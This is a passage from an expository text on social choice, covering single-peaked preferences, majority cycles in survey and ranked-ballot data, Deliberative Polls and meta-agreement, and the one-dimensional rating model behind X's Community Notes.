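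*A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) builds on the idea that members may vote against a bill because they hope for a better one. Its model gives each vote three positions, a yea with a nay on either side, and members choose the nearest, apart from random error. Their preferences can then be single-peaked even when members at both ends vote against those in the middle.

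### What ordinary voters think

Surveys can create the same confusion. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery asked 2,621 people about ten statements on immigration. People on both sides of the issue could disagree with some of the statements, such as one approving of the current level of enforcement. The standard model treated answers to these moderate statements as almost uninformative, but a model that allowed for two kinds of disagreement could account for them. The practical gain was small in this survey, since the two models' estimates of people's positions had a correlation of 0.94.

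American voters' opinions on different issues are less closely related than those of candidates for Congress, and poorly chosen questions do not fully explain the difference. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse found that the average correlation between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates and 0.23 among the public. Only about one person in nine used a liberal–conservative scale, or something like it, when discussing parties and candidates, and many people changed their answers when they were surveyed again two years later.

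Some of that inconsistency comes from measurement. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in 2008 that if one averages many questions on the same subject, the random errors partly cancel and people's opinions look much more stable. But averaging across different subjects has a cost, which David Broockman pointed out in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016). Here are two imaginary voters on a scale from 1, the most liberal policy, to 7, the most conservative:

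| Voter | Immigration | Taxes | Health care | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Both look moderate on average, though the second wants drastic change on two issues. Broockman offered survey respondents a range of policies on each issue, rather than just two, and found that many people whose averages fell near the middle held a mix of extreme views. He concluded that such averages measure how consistently people take one side, not how moderate they are.

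Varying the questions can partly distinguish the two kinds of voter. A real centrist should accept mild proposals from both sides and reject strong ones, whereas the second kind accepts some of the strong ones. Fowler, Lewis and four co-authors used this idea in *Moderates* (2023) to sort survey respondents into those whose answers fitted a position on one line, those whose views no single line described, and those who were not paying attention. Roughly seven in ten belonged to the first group, including many centrists.

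In 2018, Benjamin Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan divided up the variation in Americans' answers. A single ideological dimension accounted for only about one-seventh, stable views peculiar to each person for three-sevenths, and unstable answers for the rest. This is compatible with the earlier result, because one dimension can be the best available description of someone's opinions and still miss much of the detail. Broockman seems right that an average of a voter's positions is a poor guide to what they want on a particular issue, but wrong if he means that there are few real moderates.

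### Many issues and many options

These studies examine whether people who are liberal on one issue tend to be liberal on others. None of them directly tests whether preferences are single-peaked, which depends on how people rank several options on the same issue.

If every voter has single-peaked preferences over tax rates and over levels of immigration, and the number of voters is odd, majority rule gives a consistent ranking of the tax rates and another of the immigration levels. This is true even if voters' favourites on the two issues are unrelated, in which case one dimension summarizes the electorate badly. Even the second voter in the table can have single-peaked preferences on every issue, so Converse's findings are not an argument against deciding one issue at a time by majority vote. The reverse happens with the health bills, where one dimension describes every vote perfectly but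 the preferences behind the votes still form a cycle.

A shared dimension matters more when people choose between parties or candidates, who each take positions on many issues at once. Rankings may be single-peaked if voters care mainly about a candidate's overall place on the left–right line, but they may not be if voters judge candidates by different issues, or by competence or character, even when the line predicts their policy views well. To find out, researchers need to know how the same people compare at least three options, which yea-or-nay votes and agree-or-disagree questions don't show.

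## 253 national elections: how often majorities cycle

Surveys taken after national elections often ask people what they think of three or more parties. Researchers can turn the answers into rankings, count the majority cycles, and measure how close voters come to sharing an axis. The counts are easy to interpret, but the measure of closeness means little unless we compare it with the result for random rankings.

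### Measuring how nearly voters fit

*Proximity to single-peakedness* is the largest share of voters whose rankings are single-peaked on one common axis. In YouGov's Brexit survey it was about 88 per cent.

With three alternatives, however, this share is always at least two-thirds. A voter fits every axis except the one with their last choice in the middle. Each voter therefore fits two of the three axes, so the best axis must fit at least two-thirds of voters. With four alternatives, each ranking fits four of the 12 axes, so the minimum is one-third. With eight, it is about 0.3 per cent. A share of 70 per cent would therefore be very high for eight parties but close to the minimum for three.

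Instead of counting the voters who fit, one can count the changes that would make everyone fit. We can delete voters, delete alternatives, or swap neighbouring alternatives on the ballots. Finding the smallest number of changes is sometimes quick and sometimes NP-hard:

| Change | To make the profile single-peaked | To make it single-crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete voters | NP-hard | Quick |
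| Delete alternatives | Quick | NP-hard |
| Swap neighbours on ballots | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A computer can quickly find the fewest voters to delete so that the rest have single-crossing preferences. It puts one voter first in the line and lists, for every other voter, the pairs of alternatives on which they disagree with the first. A line is single-crossing exactly when each list contains the one before it, so the computer looks for the longest chain of such lists and repeats the search for each possible first voter. For single-peaked preferences, a computer can still try every axis when there are few alternatives, as with the French candidates.

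### Almost everyone is not enough

No proximity score below 100 per cent rules out a cycle. Suppose that 50 voters rank three alternatives in the order A, B, C, another 50 rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. All but the last voter fit the axis A–B–C, so proximity is 99 per cent. Yet A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

High scores do make cycles unlikely. The political scientist Richard Niemi showed in 1969 that the chance of a cycle falls as the share of voters who fit an axis rises, and that it falls faster in larger groups. Suppose that 80 per cent of a large electorate fit the axis A–B–C, with the four fitting rankings equally common, and that everyone else puts B last. Three of the four fitting rankings put B above A, so B beats A with three-quarters of 80 per cent, or 60 per cent of the vote. B beats C by the same margin, so there is no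 cycle, whatever the result between A and C. If only two-thirds of the voters fit, B's share falls to exactly 50 per cent. This argument does not apply to the 101 voters, because two of the four fitting rankings have no supporters among them.

### What random voters look like

The usual baseline is the *impartial culture*, in which each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with every possible ranking equally likely. It shows what a score would be if voters had nothing in common, though it is not a realistic model of voters.

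With three alternatives and n voters, 3 × 4^n profiles fit some axis if we count each axis separately. This counts a profile twice when all the voters share a last choice, which happens in 3 × 2^n profiles, so 3 × 4^n − 3 × 2^n of the 6^n profiles are single-peaked. Karpov, in *Structure of single-peaked preferences*, derives a formula for any number of alternatives. It gives these chances that random voters share an axis:

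| Voters | Three alternatives | Four alternatives | Five alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 78% | 36% | 11% |
| 5 | 38% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.02% | Almost 0 |

Three voters with random rankings of three alternatives will therefore usually look single-peaked. Larger random groups almost never fit an axis perfectly, but the best axis still fits more than the minimum possible share of voters, because researchers choose it after seeing the rankings. With 100 random voters and three alternatives, it fits about 72 per cent of voters on average.

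Swap counts also need a baseline for comparison. In *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) generated elections with eight candidates and 96 voters. Random rankings needed 7.0 swaps per voter to become single-peaked, where two opposite rankings are 28 swaps apart. Rankings based on distance needed 2.8 swaps per voter in a square and 3.6 in a cube. So an election that needs three swaps per voter is much closer to single-peaked than random rankings are, but no closer than one whose voters have two independent concerns.

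Cycles are fairly common in the impartial culture. As the number of voters grows, the chance that three alternatives form a cycle approaches 8.8 per cent. With nine alternatives, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner approaches 45 per cent.

### Surveys from 59 countries

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) measures how often majority preferences cycle in real electorates. It uses data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, in which national research teams ask a common set of questions after elections. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Someone who rates B above A and A above C counts as ranking them B, A, C. Equal ratings count as ties, and a party that a respondent did not rate goes last.

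The data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021, with 424,413 respondents. Barbaro and Kurella compared every pair of parties or candidates in each election. They found only one cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner, in Peru's 2011 presidential election.

A survey could miss a cycle, or show one that did not exist, because of who happened to answer. To allow for this, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey, each the same size as the original, with some respondents appearing more than once and others not at all. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no resample produced a cycle. Even for the Peruvian presidential election, 74 per cent of the resamples gave a transitive order. When they weighted the Peruvian respondents to correct for under-represented groups, the cycle disappeared and Alejandro Toledo became the Condorcet winner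 in 97 per cent of resamples. Weights were available for only some elections. In one of these, Croatia in 2007, weighting made cycles more common, though they still appeared in only 11 per cent of resamples.

The article mentions only two parliamentary elections in which a noteworthy share of resamples cycled, Peru's in 2011 (18 per cent) and Iceland's in 2003 (11 per cent). But Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material to 'On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox'* (2025) lists six more in which between 4.7 and 8.2 per cent of resamples cycled, which does not match the article's counts. None of these figures makes a cycle likely in any particular election.

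Cycles among parties that all lose to the winner were nearly as rare. The 253 elections contain 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, and five had a cycle. Voters who ranked them at random would have produced about 710 cycles.

According to the surveys, Chirac was the Condorcet winner in the French election of 2002 and Le Pen would have lost to every other candidate one-on-one, although the data for that year are ratings of the candidates' parties.

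### Why the centre matters

None of the conditions that guarantee transitive majorities explains these results. Barbaro and Kurella point out that virtually every possible ranking occurs in a large dataset, so value restriction fails. Voters also differ along more than one dimension. In a statistical analysis, it took three dimensions to describe the ratings in 49 per cent of elections and two in another 34 per cent. The distance between a respondent and a party on the left–right scale accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. That is a large share for a single measure, but other considerations could account for much of the rest.

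What keeps majorities consistent, they argue, is that voters seldom put the party in the middle last. This is Niemi's argument again.

The Dutch election of 2017 was the closest contest they examined. From left to right, the three parties involved were GroenLinks (GL), the centrist D66 and the conservative VVD. These are the survey's counts:

| Ranking without ties | Respondents | Ranking with one tie | Respondents |
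| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VVD, D66, GL | 127 | VVD first, others tied | 75 |
| GL, D66, VVD | 99 | GL first, others tied | 50 |
| D66, VVD, GL | 47 | D66 first, others tied | 27 |
| D66, GL, VVD | 32 | VVD last, others tied | 137 |
| VVD, GL, D66 | 51 | GL last, others tied | 76 |
| GL, VVD, D66 | 50 | D66 last, others tied | 24 |

The other 143 of the 938 respondents did not distinguish between the three parties. All six strict rankings occur, but only 125 people put D66 alone in last place, compared with 250 for GL and 268 for the VVD. D66 beats the VVD by 342 to 327 and GL by 309 to 274, and the VVD beats GL by 376 to 368.

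A slightly different sample would have been unlikely to produce a cycle, even though the margins are only 15 and 8. A cycle would require GL to overtake the VVD and the VVD to overtake D66, while D66 stayed ahead of GL. The first two changes work against each other. Extra respondents who rank GL, D66, VVD, for example, would help GL catch the VVD but also add to D66's lead over the VVD. Of the six strict rankings, only GL, VVD, D66 helps both changes, and just 50 people hold it. The supplement reports cycles in 0.01 per cent of resamples for this election. That looks too low, since a rough calculation from the counts gives about 2 per cent for these three parties alone, though both figures are small.

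### Ties and missing winners

Ties affect who wins more than they affect whether there is a cycle. Among the 406 Dutch respondents who ranked all three parties strictly, the VVD beats D66 by 228 to 178 and is the Condorcet winner. D66 wins in the full survey mainly because 137 people liked D66 and GL equally and the VVD less. The majority relation is transitive in both groups.

An 11-point scale produces many such ties, and some of them may hide a slight preference. To test whether this mattered, Barbaro and Kurella added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, which breaks nearly all ties. They again ran 10,000 trials per election. In four elections, cycles appeared in more than 5 per cent of the trials. Peru in 2011 again had the highest share, at about 11 per cent.

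Ties may also help explain a result that at first seems to contradict Barbaro and Kurella's. By their account, Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that the vast majority had no strict Condorcet winner, though each had at least one party that no other beat. The lack of a strict winner is not evidence of a cycle. Whether one party beats another also depends on what counts as a majority. In the Dutch example, the winning totals of 342, 309 and 376 are all less than half of the 938 respondents. If a majority had to include more than half of all respondents, none of the three parties would beat another, and all three would be weak Condorcet winners.

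### What party surveys leave out

Earlier research suggested that cycles were more common. By 2014, published studies had covered 265 elections and other votes and reported 25 cycles. That is about 9 per cent, which is close to the rate for random voters and three alternatives, though probably by coincidence. Many of the studies concerned small groups, and researchers have more reason to write up a vote with a cycle than one without. Barbaro and Kurella did not choose elections because they had paradoxes. In the earlier literature, they found only two national elections that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

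They could not test the second of these with their own data. In most American presidential elections, the survey asked for ratings of only two candidates, and a cycle needs at least three. In other countries, the researchers who designed the questionnaire also chose which parties to include. The data therefore cannot show cycles involving candidates who never stood or parties too small to make the list.

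A bigger limitation is that the surveys compare parties rather than policies. McKelvey's theorem concerns people who can propose any combination of budgets, whereas voters in an election choose among a few packages that politicians have already put together. Parties have good reasons to avoid positions that most voters would rank last. So the near-absence of cycles among parties is strong evidence about elections, but little evidence about what would happen in a legislature that could amend a bill without limit.

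### Ranked ballots

Ballots on which voters rank the candidates avoid some of the problems with ratings. *BallotRank* (2026) brings together several collections of them:

| Ballots | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

An American exception is the 2022 election for an Oakland school director. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes it as the first documented majority cycle in an election where voters could rank all the candidates. The only earlier cycle among hundreds of elections was in a 2021 Minneapolis city council race.

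Many Scottish voters rank only a few candidates. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) warns that such short ballots probably make voting paradoxes look rarer than they would if everyone ranked every candidate. Paradoxes look more common in the online polls, where about a quarter of cases have no winner. But anyone can set up such a poll for any purpose, and small groups often tie, so this share is only an upper limit on how often cycles occur at the top.

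The results also depend on what the "voters" are. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) includes rankings of cities and sports seasons in which each race ranks the competitors. Across all its data, 86 per cent of elections have a strict Condorcet winner and another 8 per cent have only a weak one. For the city rankings the figures are 37 and 28 per cent, so about a third have neither. Such rankings have no shared left-right order, and they illustrate that political majorities are consistent because of how voters see parties, not because of majority rule itself.

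Faliszewski and colleagues took 3,102 real elections with three to 15 candidates and counted the fewest swaps needed to make the rankings in each one single-peaked or group-separable. In group-separable preferences, voters split the candidates into blocks. Sports results were mostly closer to group-separable, rankings from charts were much more often closer to single-peaked, and rankings from experiments divided about evenly. An election could be closer to one structure and still be far from both. In simulated elections, making the rankings fit a structure with the fewest possible swaps often changed the winner.

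*Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) compares real elections with random ones in another way, by plotting each election as a point on a map, with similar elections near each other. At one landmark all voters agree, at another every ranking is equally common, and at a third half the voters hold one ranking and the other half hold its reverse. Real elections rarely fall near the third landmark, so electorates seldom split into two camps with exactly opposite rankings.

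Such a map cannot show whether majorities cycle, because it uses only the share of voters who put each candidate in each position. In Condorcet's cycle, every candidate comes first, second and last equally often. The same is true when all six rankings are equally common, which makes every pairwise vote a tie, so both profiles would be at the same point on the map.

### Whether one person's answers have a peak

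All these studies assume that each person has coherent preferences, and test whether majority rule combines those preferences into a consistent ranking. Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, tested a more basic assumption, that a single person's survey answers are consistent with having one ideal answer.

In the weeks after the June 2024 European election, 469 people in France rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that policies should support disadvantaged groups, and how much they agreed that policies should support groups that contribute to the economy. They then answered both questions 19 more times, each time under a constraint that usually kept them from giving their ideal answers.

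Suppose that the two answers must add up to 8 and someone chooses 5 and 3. Their ideal cannot be 7 and 1, because they could have chosen 6 and 2, which is closer to it on both questions. Their ideal must be at least as high as 5 and 3 on both questions or at least as low on both. Other constraints make the two answers rise and fall together, and choices under those constraints rule out different regions. After enough rounds, we can check whether any ideal point is compatible with all the choices.

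On average, one ideal point could account for about 15 of the 19 choices. For half the respondents, the best-fitting points covered less than 1 per cent of the possible answers, so the method locates the ideal quite precisely. Simulated respondents who chose at random never passed all 19 rounds, but this is a weak baseline for a score of 15 because it does not show how many rounds a random respondent would pass on average.

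The test also checks only some consequences of single-peakedness, so a person could pass it without having single-peaked preferences. A person who fails it may still have single-peaked preferences, since some respondents may have been careless or confused by the sliders. Seror did not pay people for consistent answers, because payment might have created the pattern being tested for. Even a perfect score for everybody would show only that each person had a peak, and they could still disagree about which alternatives lie between which others.

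## Deliberative Polls: whether discussion creates a shared dimension

Six electric utilities in Texas asked random samples of people how their regions should meet the demand for electricity. The participants ranked four options, spent a weekend discussing them, and ranked them again. At one utility, SWEPCO, the best common axis fitted 41 per cent of participants before the weekend and 56 per cent afterwards.

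These events were *Deliberative Polls*, in which organizers interview a random sample and send balanced briefing materials to those who agree to attend. Participants then alternate between small groups led by trained moderators and sessions in which they question panels of experts or policy makers. At the end they answer the original questions again.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

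The political theorists David Miller and John Dryzek and the philosopher Christian List, among others, argued that discussion can protect majority rule from cycles even if people still disagree about what to do. They only need to agree on what they are disagreeing about, which List called *meta-agreement*. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, describe three steps, using coal, natural gas and wind power as an example:

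1. The participants come to see the choice as a trade-off between low cost and a clean environment.
2. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas cleaner but dearer, and wind cleaner and dearer still, so they all put the options in that order.
3. Each participant forms preferences that are single-peaked on that order.

Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks wind first, gas second and coal third. Someone who cares most about cost ranks them in the reverse order, but neither person puts gas last.

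Although Riker thought cycles made election results meaningless, he wrote in 1982 that discussion might give voters a common view of the political dimension. He expected this to happen only on minor issues.

### Thirteen issues before and after

List and colleagues tested the idea with nine Deliberative Polls covering 13 issues. Proximity to single-peakedness, the largest share of participants who fit one common axis, rose by 10.1 percentage points on average. The rise depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

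| Prior attention | Issues | Before, per cent | After, per cent | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Electricity policies in six Texas polls; sharing tax revenue in New Haven | 48.6 | 62.7 | +14.1 |
| Moderate | Goals for electricity policy in three Texas polls | 30.8 | 42.4 | +11.6 |
| High | Australia's head of state; the British monarchy; New Haven's airport | 75.1 | 74.5 | −0.6 |

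By a rough calculation, about 200 people who ranked four options at random would score 38 per cent. Three of the Texas polls on electricity policies started between 37 and 41 per cent, so their participants' rankings had hardly any common structure at first. These three polls finished between 50 and 56 per cent.

List and colleagues suggest that everyday debate had already created much of the shared dimension on the high-attention issues. But each of these issues had only three options, and random rankings of three options would score about 70 per cent. The British poll on the monarchy started at 65 per cent and stayed there. It had plenty of room to improve, so earlier debate does not convincingly explain the lack of change in that case.

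Discussion did not usually increase agreement on the best option. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the results, which gives the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite. That chance fell by 4.6 points on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues. At SWEPCO it fell from 52 to 37 per cent, even as more people came to fit a common axis.

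Every issue had an option that lost to no other, both before and after the discussion, so there were no cycles at the top for discussion to remove. The polls are evidence that discussion can strengthen a condition that makes cycles less likely, but not that it prevented any.

### Learning or following cues

People could also move closer to a common axis by taking cues from politicians. If politicians' preferences are nearly single-peaked and each participant copies the ranking of a politician they like, the participants' rankings will be nearly single-peaked too, even if no one has thought about a dimension.

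To look for signs of learning, List and colleagues divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. On the ten issues with suitable questions, proximity rose by 14.7 points among the better informed and by 5.2 among the rest. On the three high-attention issues, it rose by 8.1 points among the better informed and fell by 10.6 among the rest.

This makes mere cue-taking less plausible but does not rule it out. Participants were not randomly assigned to be well informed, and those who pay attention at a weekend event may learn more facts, answer ranking questions more carefully and also notice which politicians support what.

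### When the axis changes

The precision of these scores is hard to estimate because the best axis is chosen after the rankings are collected, and a new sample might have a different one. List and colleagues calculated approximate margins of error by treating the axes as fixed. On that basis, nine of the 13 changes were statistically significant.

The best axis also changed during the weekend on eight issues. With three options, the best axis is the one whose middle option the fewest people rank last. Before the Australian poll, the middle option was a republic with a directly elected president, and the axis fitted 83 per cent of participants. Afterwards it was a republic whose parliament appoints the president, and the new axis fitted 78 per cent.

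The overall score fell, but among the better-informed participants it rose from 79 per cent on the old axis to 88 per cent on the new one. Among the others it fell from 86 to 68 per cent, partly because many still had rankings that fitted the old axis. A lower score can therefore mean that a group is partway from one shared axis to another. Discussion seems to have caused the change, since the old axis remained the best fit among people who had not attended.

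The Texas polls raise a different doubt. Five of them offered essentially the same four options: fossil fuels, renewables, conservation and buying electricity from elsewhere. After the discussions, these were the best axes:

| Best axis | Polls |
| --- | --- |
| Fossil fuels, renewables, conservation, buying | 2 |
| Renewables, conservation, fossil fuels, buying | 2 |
| Fossil fuels, conservation, renewables, buying | 1 |

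If the participants had discovered a dimension that was already there, we would expect the same axis in every group. Each group may have constructed its own, or several axes may have fitted about equally well and one fitted best by chance.

### The New Haven experiment

A rise in single-peakedness between two interviews might come from the briefing materials or from conversations at home. To isolate the effect of the formal discussions, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, varied the order of topics at a Deliberative Poll in March 2002. The 132 participants, from New Haven, Connecticut, and its surrounding towns, discussed the future of the regional airport and whether towns should share property-tax revenue from new businesses.

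The organizers randomly chose eight small groups to start with the airport and eight to start with revenue sharing. Participants ranked the options in the first telephone interview, after the first session, and at the end of the weekend. These were the proximity scores:

| Issue | Discussed first | Before, per cent | After first session, per cent | At the end, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
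| Revenue sharing | Revenue sharing | 47 | 78 | 76 |
| Revenue sharing | Airport | 56 | 63 | 84 |
| Airport | Airport | 80 | 81 | 86 |
| Airport | Revenue sharing | 82 | 88 | 84 |

On revenue sharing, the score rose by 31 points among the half who had just discussed it and by seven among the half who had not. (An early manuscript gives the first figure as 21 in its text, but its table implies 31.) After the second half discussed it, their score rose by 21 points while the first half's fell by two. Everyone who attended had received the same briefing materials, so the materials cannot explain the difference.

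The order of discussion made little difference on the airport issue. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on expanding the airport and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so people had probably thought much more about the airport than about revenue sharing beforehand.

This is the best evidence that discussion itself can bring people closer to a common axis, though it comes from one issue in one place. Members of a small group influence one another, so 132 people in 16 groups provide less information than 132 separate people would. Each session also combined conversation with questions to experts, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

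### Whether a shared axis means a shared understanding

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, accept that discussion may make preferences more single-peaked but doubt that meta-agreement is the reason. People's preferences can fit a common axis even if they think about the issue differently. For example, feminists and liberals with different ideas of equality may all support gender quotas, each for their own reasons.

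Agreeing on a dimension is not enough for single-peaked preferences either. Ottonelli and Porello discuss two examples from the economist Jonathan Aldred. People might agree that hair colour is what matters, but colours have no natural order. Or they might agree on hair length, which has a natural order, and still prefer both very short and very long hair to anything in between.

For the three steps to work, everyone must also mean the same thing by the words they use and agree on the facts about each option. The two competing values must rank the options in exactly opposite orders. Cost and cleanliness would not meet this condition if wind power were both cleaner and cheaper than coal. Ottonelli and Porello argue that this much agreement may be harder to reach than agreement on a ranking, and that it leaves little room for different views of the world.

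They also object to calling people irrational if they accept the first two steps but not the third. Suppose a group must choose between banning religious schools, allowing private ones and funding public ones, and agrees that the issue is the availability of religious education. One member ranks public funding first, a ban second and private schools last. That person may think religious schooling should be open to everyone or to nobody. The group had not really agreed on what the issue was, but this became clear only when members ranked the options.

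These objections apply more to the explanation than to the measured rise. In the polls, more rankings fitted an axis after discussion, but participants were not asked what they thought the axis was.

### The power to choose the dimension

If discussion does create a shared dimension, whoever chooses that dimension can influence the result. Suppose that 100 people in a country that imports some of its coal and all of its gas are choosing an energy source. They might discuss the trade-off between cost and cleanliness, or they might discuss dependence on imported fuel. Their favourites are the same either way:

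| Favourite | People | Ranking after discussing cost and cleanliness | Ranking after discussing imports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind | 40 | Wind, gas, coal | Wind, coal, gas |
| Gas | 35 | Gas, wind, coal | Gas, coal, wind |
| Coal | 25 | Coal, gas, wind | Coal, wind, gas |

After the first discussion, gas is in the middle of the axis and beats wind by 60 to 40 and coal by 75 to 25. After the second, coal is in the middle and beats wind by 60 to 40 and gas by 65 to 35. Preferences are single-peaked in both groups, so neither has a majority cycle, but the groups choose different fuels.

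Moderators at Deliberative Polls try not to steer people towards any option, and the briefing materials give arguments on each side. However, materials can be fair to every option and still favour one way of seeing the issue. The choice of options can have the same effect. In New Haven, the options ranged from full local control of tax revenue to compulsory sharing, with voluntary agreements and state incentives in between, so the list itself almost defined the axis. Revenue sharing had the largest rise of the 13 issues, 28.8 points.

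*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) mentions deliberately choosing alternatives that make single-peaked preferences likely, and calls the merits of this debatable. The practice seems reasonable when the question is about how much of something to have. For other questions, it may avoid a cycle by leaving out the considerations that divide people.

### Simulated discussions

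Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to study when discussion helps. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, explains how their model works. Voters announce their rankings one at a time, and after each announcement every other voter adopts the ranking with the lowest value of

b × (distance from own ranking)² + (1 − b) × (distance from announced ranking)².

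Here b is the voter's bias towards their own opinion, from 0 to 1. One way to measure distance is to count the pairs of alternatives on which two rankings disagree. With three alternatives, a voter who disagrees with the speaker on one pair keeps their ranking if b is above 1/2. The threshold is 3/4 for two pairs and 5/6 for all three.

A small example shows how discussion can create a cycle. Suppose that b is 0.8 and three voters have these rankings:

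| | Before voter 1 speaks | After voter 1 speaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Voter 2 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Voter 3 | C, B, A | C, A, B |

At first, the majority ranking is B, C, A. Voter 2 disagrees with voter 1 on two pairs and does not move. Voter 3 disagrees with voter 1 on all three and moves by one swap, to either B, C, A or C, A, B, which are equally good compromises. If voter 3 picks C, A, B, the result is Condorcet's cycle. Any two voters then disagree on two pairs, so nobody moves again.

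If b is below 1/2, voters adopt any announced ranking that differs from their own on only one pair, and they move closer to rankings that differ on more. Cycles then tend to disappear because people come to share a ranking rather than a dimension.

In their simulations, Rafiee Rad and Roy likewise found that discussion tends to create cycles when voters are strongly biased towards their own opinions. When they let voters be indifferent between alternatives, discussion tended to bring preferences closer to being *single-plateaued*, which is like single-peaked except that a voter may have several neighbouring favourites. These results did not depend on whether the voters reached meta-agreement.

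The voters in this model have rankings but no ideas about what the issue is. Sahrani therefore built another model, in which people also have policy positions and beliefs about where candidates stand on each policy. They repeatedly average both with those of other people, giving more weight to people they trust. This reduced cycles and increased proximity to single-peakedness. But averaging also makes people's policy positions more alike, so the model does not cleanly separate agreement about the dimension from agreement about what to do.

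Sahrani compared the model with data from America in One Room, a large deliberative event held before the 2020 US presidential election. The model reproduced some of the changes in participants' opinions, but the event did not collect full rankings, so the data cannot show whether preferences became more single-peaked.

Discussion does not make voting strategyproof either. Sahrani points out that we can treat a discussion with fixed rules and the vote that follows as a single voting rule that turns people's initial rankings into a winner. If those rankings are unrestricted and at least three alternatives can win, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that, unless the rule is a dictatorship, someone can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their views during the discussion.

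## Community Notes and language models: fitting few dimensions to many users

Users of the social network X can write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other users then rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's Community Notes system selects notes that raters find helpful even though those raters usually disagree with each other. If it selected the notes with the best average ratings, whichever political side had more raters could decide what appeared. To work out who disagrees with whom, the system gives every rater and note a position on a single line, using only the ratings.

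### The rating formula

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, describe the basic model, which predicts that rater u will give note n a rating of

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The constant μ is the same for everyone, and i_u is higher for more generous raters. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note's *quality score*, i_n, measures how helpful raters find the note, adjusted for their viewpoints.

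A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. A computer looks for the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty weight is 0.15 for i_u and i_n but only 0.03 for the positions. The model therefore explains the ratings by viewpoint as far as possible, so a note that only one side likes tends to get a low quality score.

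X's documentation has long given a quality score of 0.40 as the basic threshold for publishing a note. The note's position must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and X applies further checks on the raters and their ratings. In November 2025 X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings, according to a public comment that the Oversight Board (2025) published. By 2026 X was running several versions of the model, including some for particular topics and groups of raters, but each still used one axis.

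### Why one axis gives single-crossing preferences

When we compare one rater's predicted ratings of two notes, μ and i_u cancel. The rater prefers note n to note m if

(i_n − i_m) + f_u × (f_n − f_m)

is positive. This difference rises or falls steadily as we move along the line of raters, so the predicted preferences are single-crossing, for the same reason that preferences over tax rates were when we ordered voters by income.

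This example adds a third note to one from Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*. It leaves out μ and i_u, so the predictions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1:

| Note | Quality | Position | Rater at −0.5 | Rater at 0 | Rater at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | −1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

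The three raters rank the notes A, C, B; A, B, C; and B, C, A. Each note is somebody's last choice, so these preferences are not single-peaked. But the majority ranking is A, B, C, the same as the middle rater's.

Raters in this model have no ideal point. Someone on the right likes a note more the further right it is, without limit. Preferences based on squared distance are a special case, because for a rater at x and a note at p,

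−(x − p)² = −x² + 2px − p².

The first term depends only on the rater, and the second is a product of positions. The third depends only on the note, so the model counts it as part of the note's quality. If raters judge notes by distance, a note therefore gets a low quality score just for being far from zero. Gamba and colleagues simulated ratings of this kind and found that the model no longer recovered the notes' true quality, even when the average rater was neutral.

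The formula's predictions would be single-crossing even if we fitted it to random numbers, so this property is not a discovery about X's users.

### The rater at zero

For a rater at position zero, the product of the rater's and note's positions is zero, so the predicted ratings differ only by the notes' quality. Ranking notes by quality therefore gives the same order as that rater's predicted ratings.

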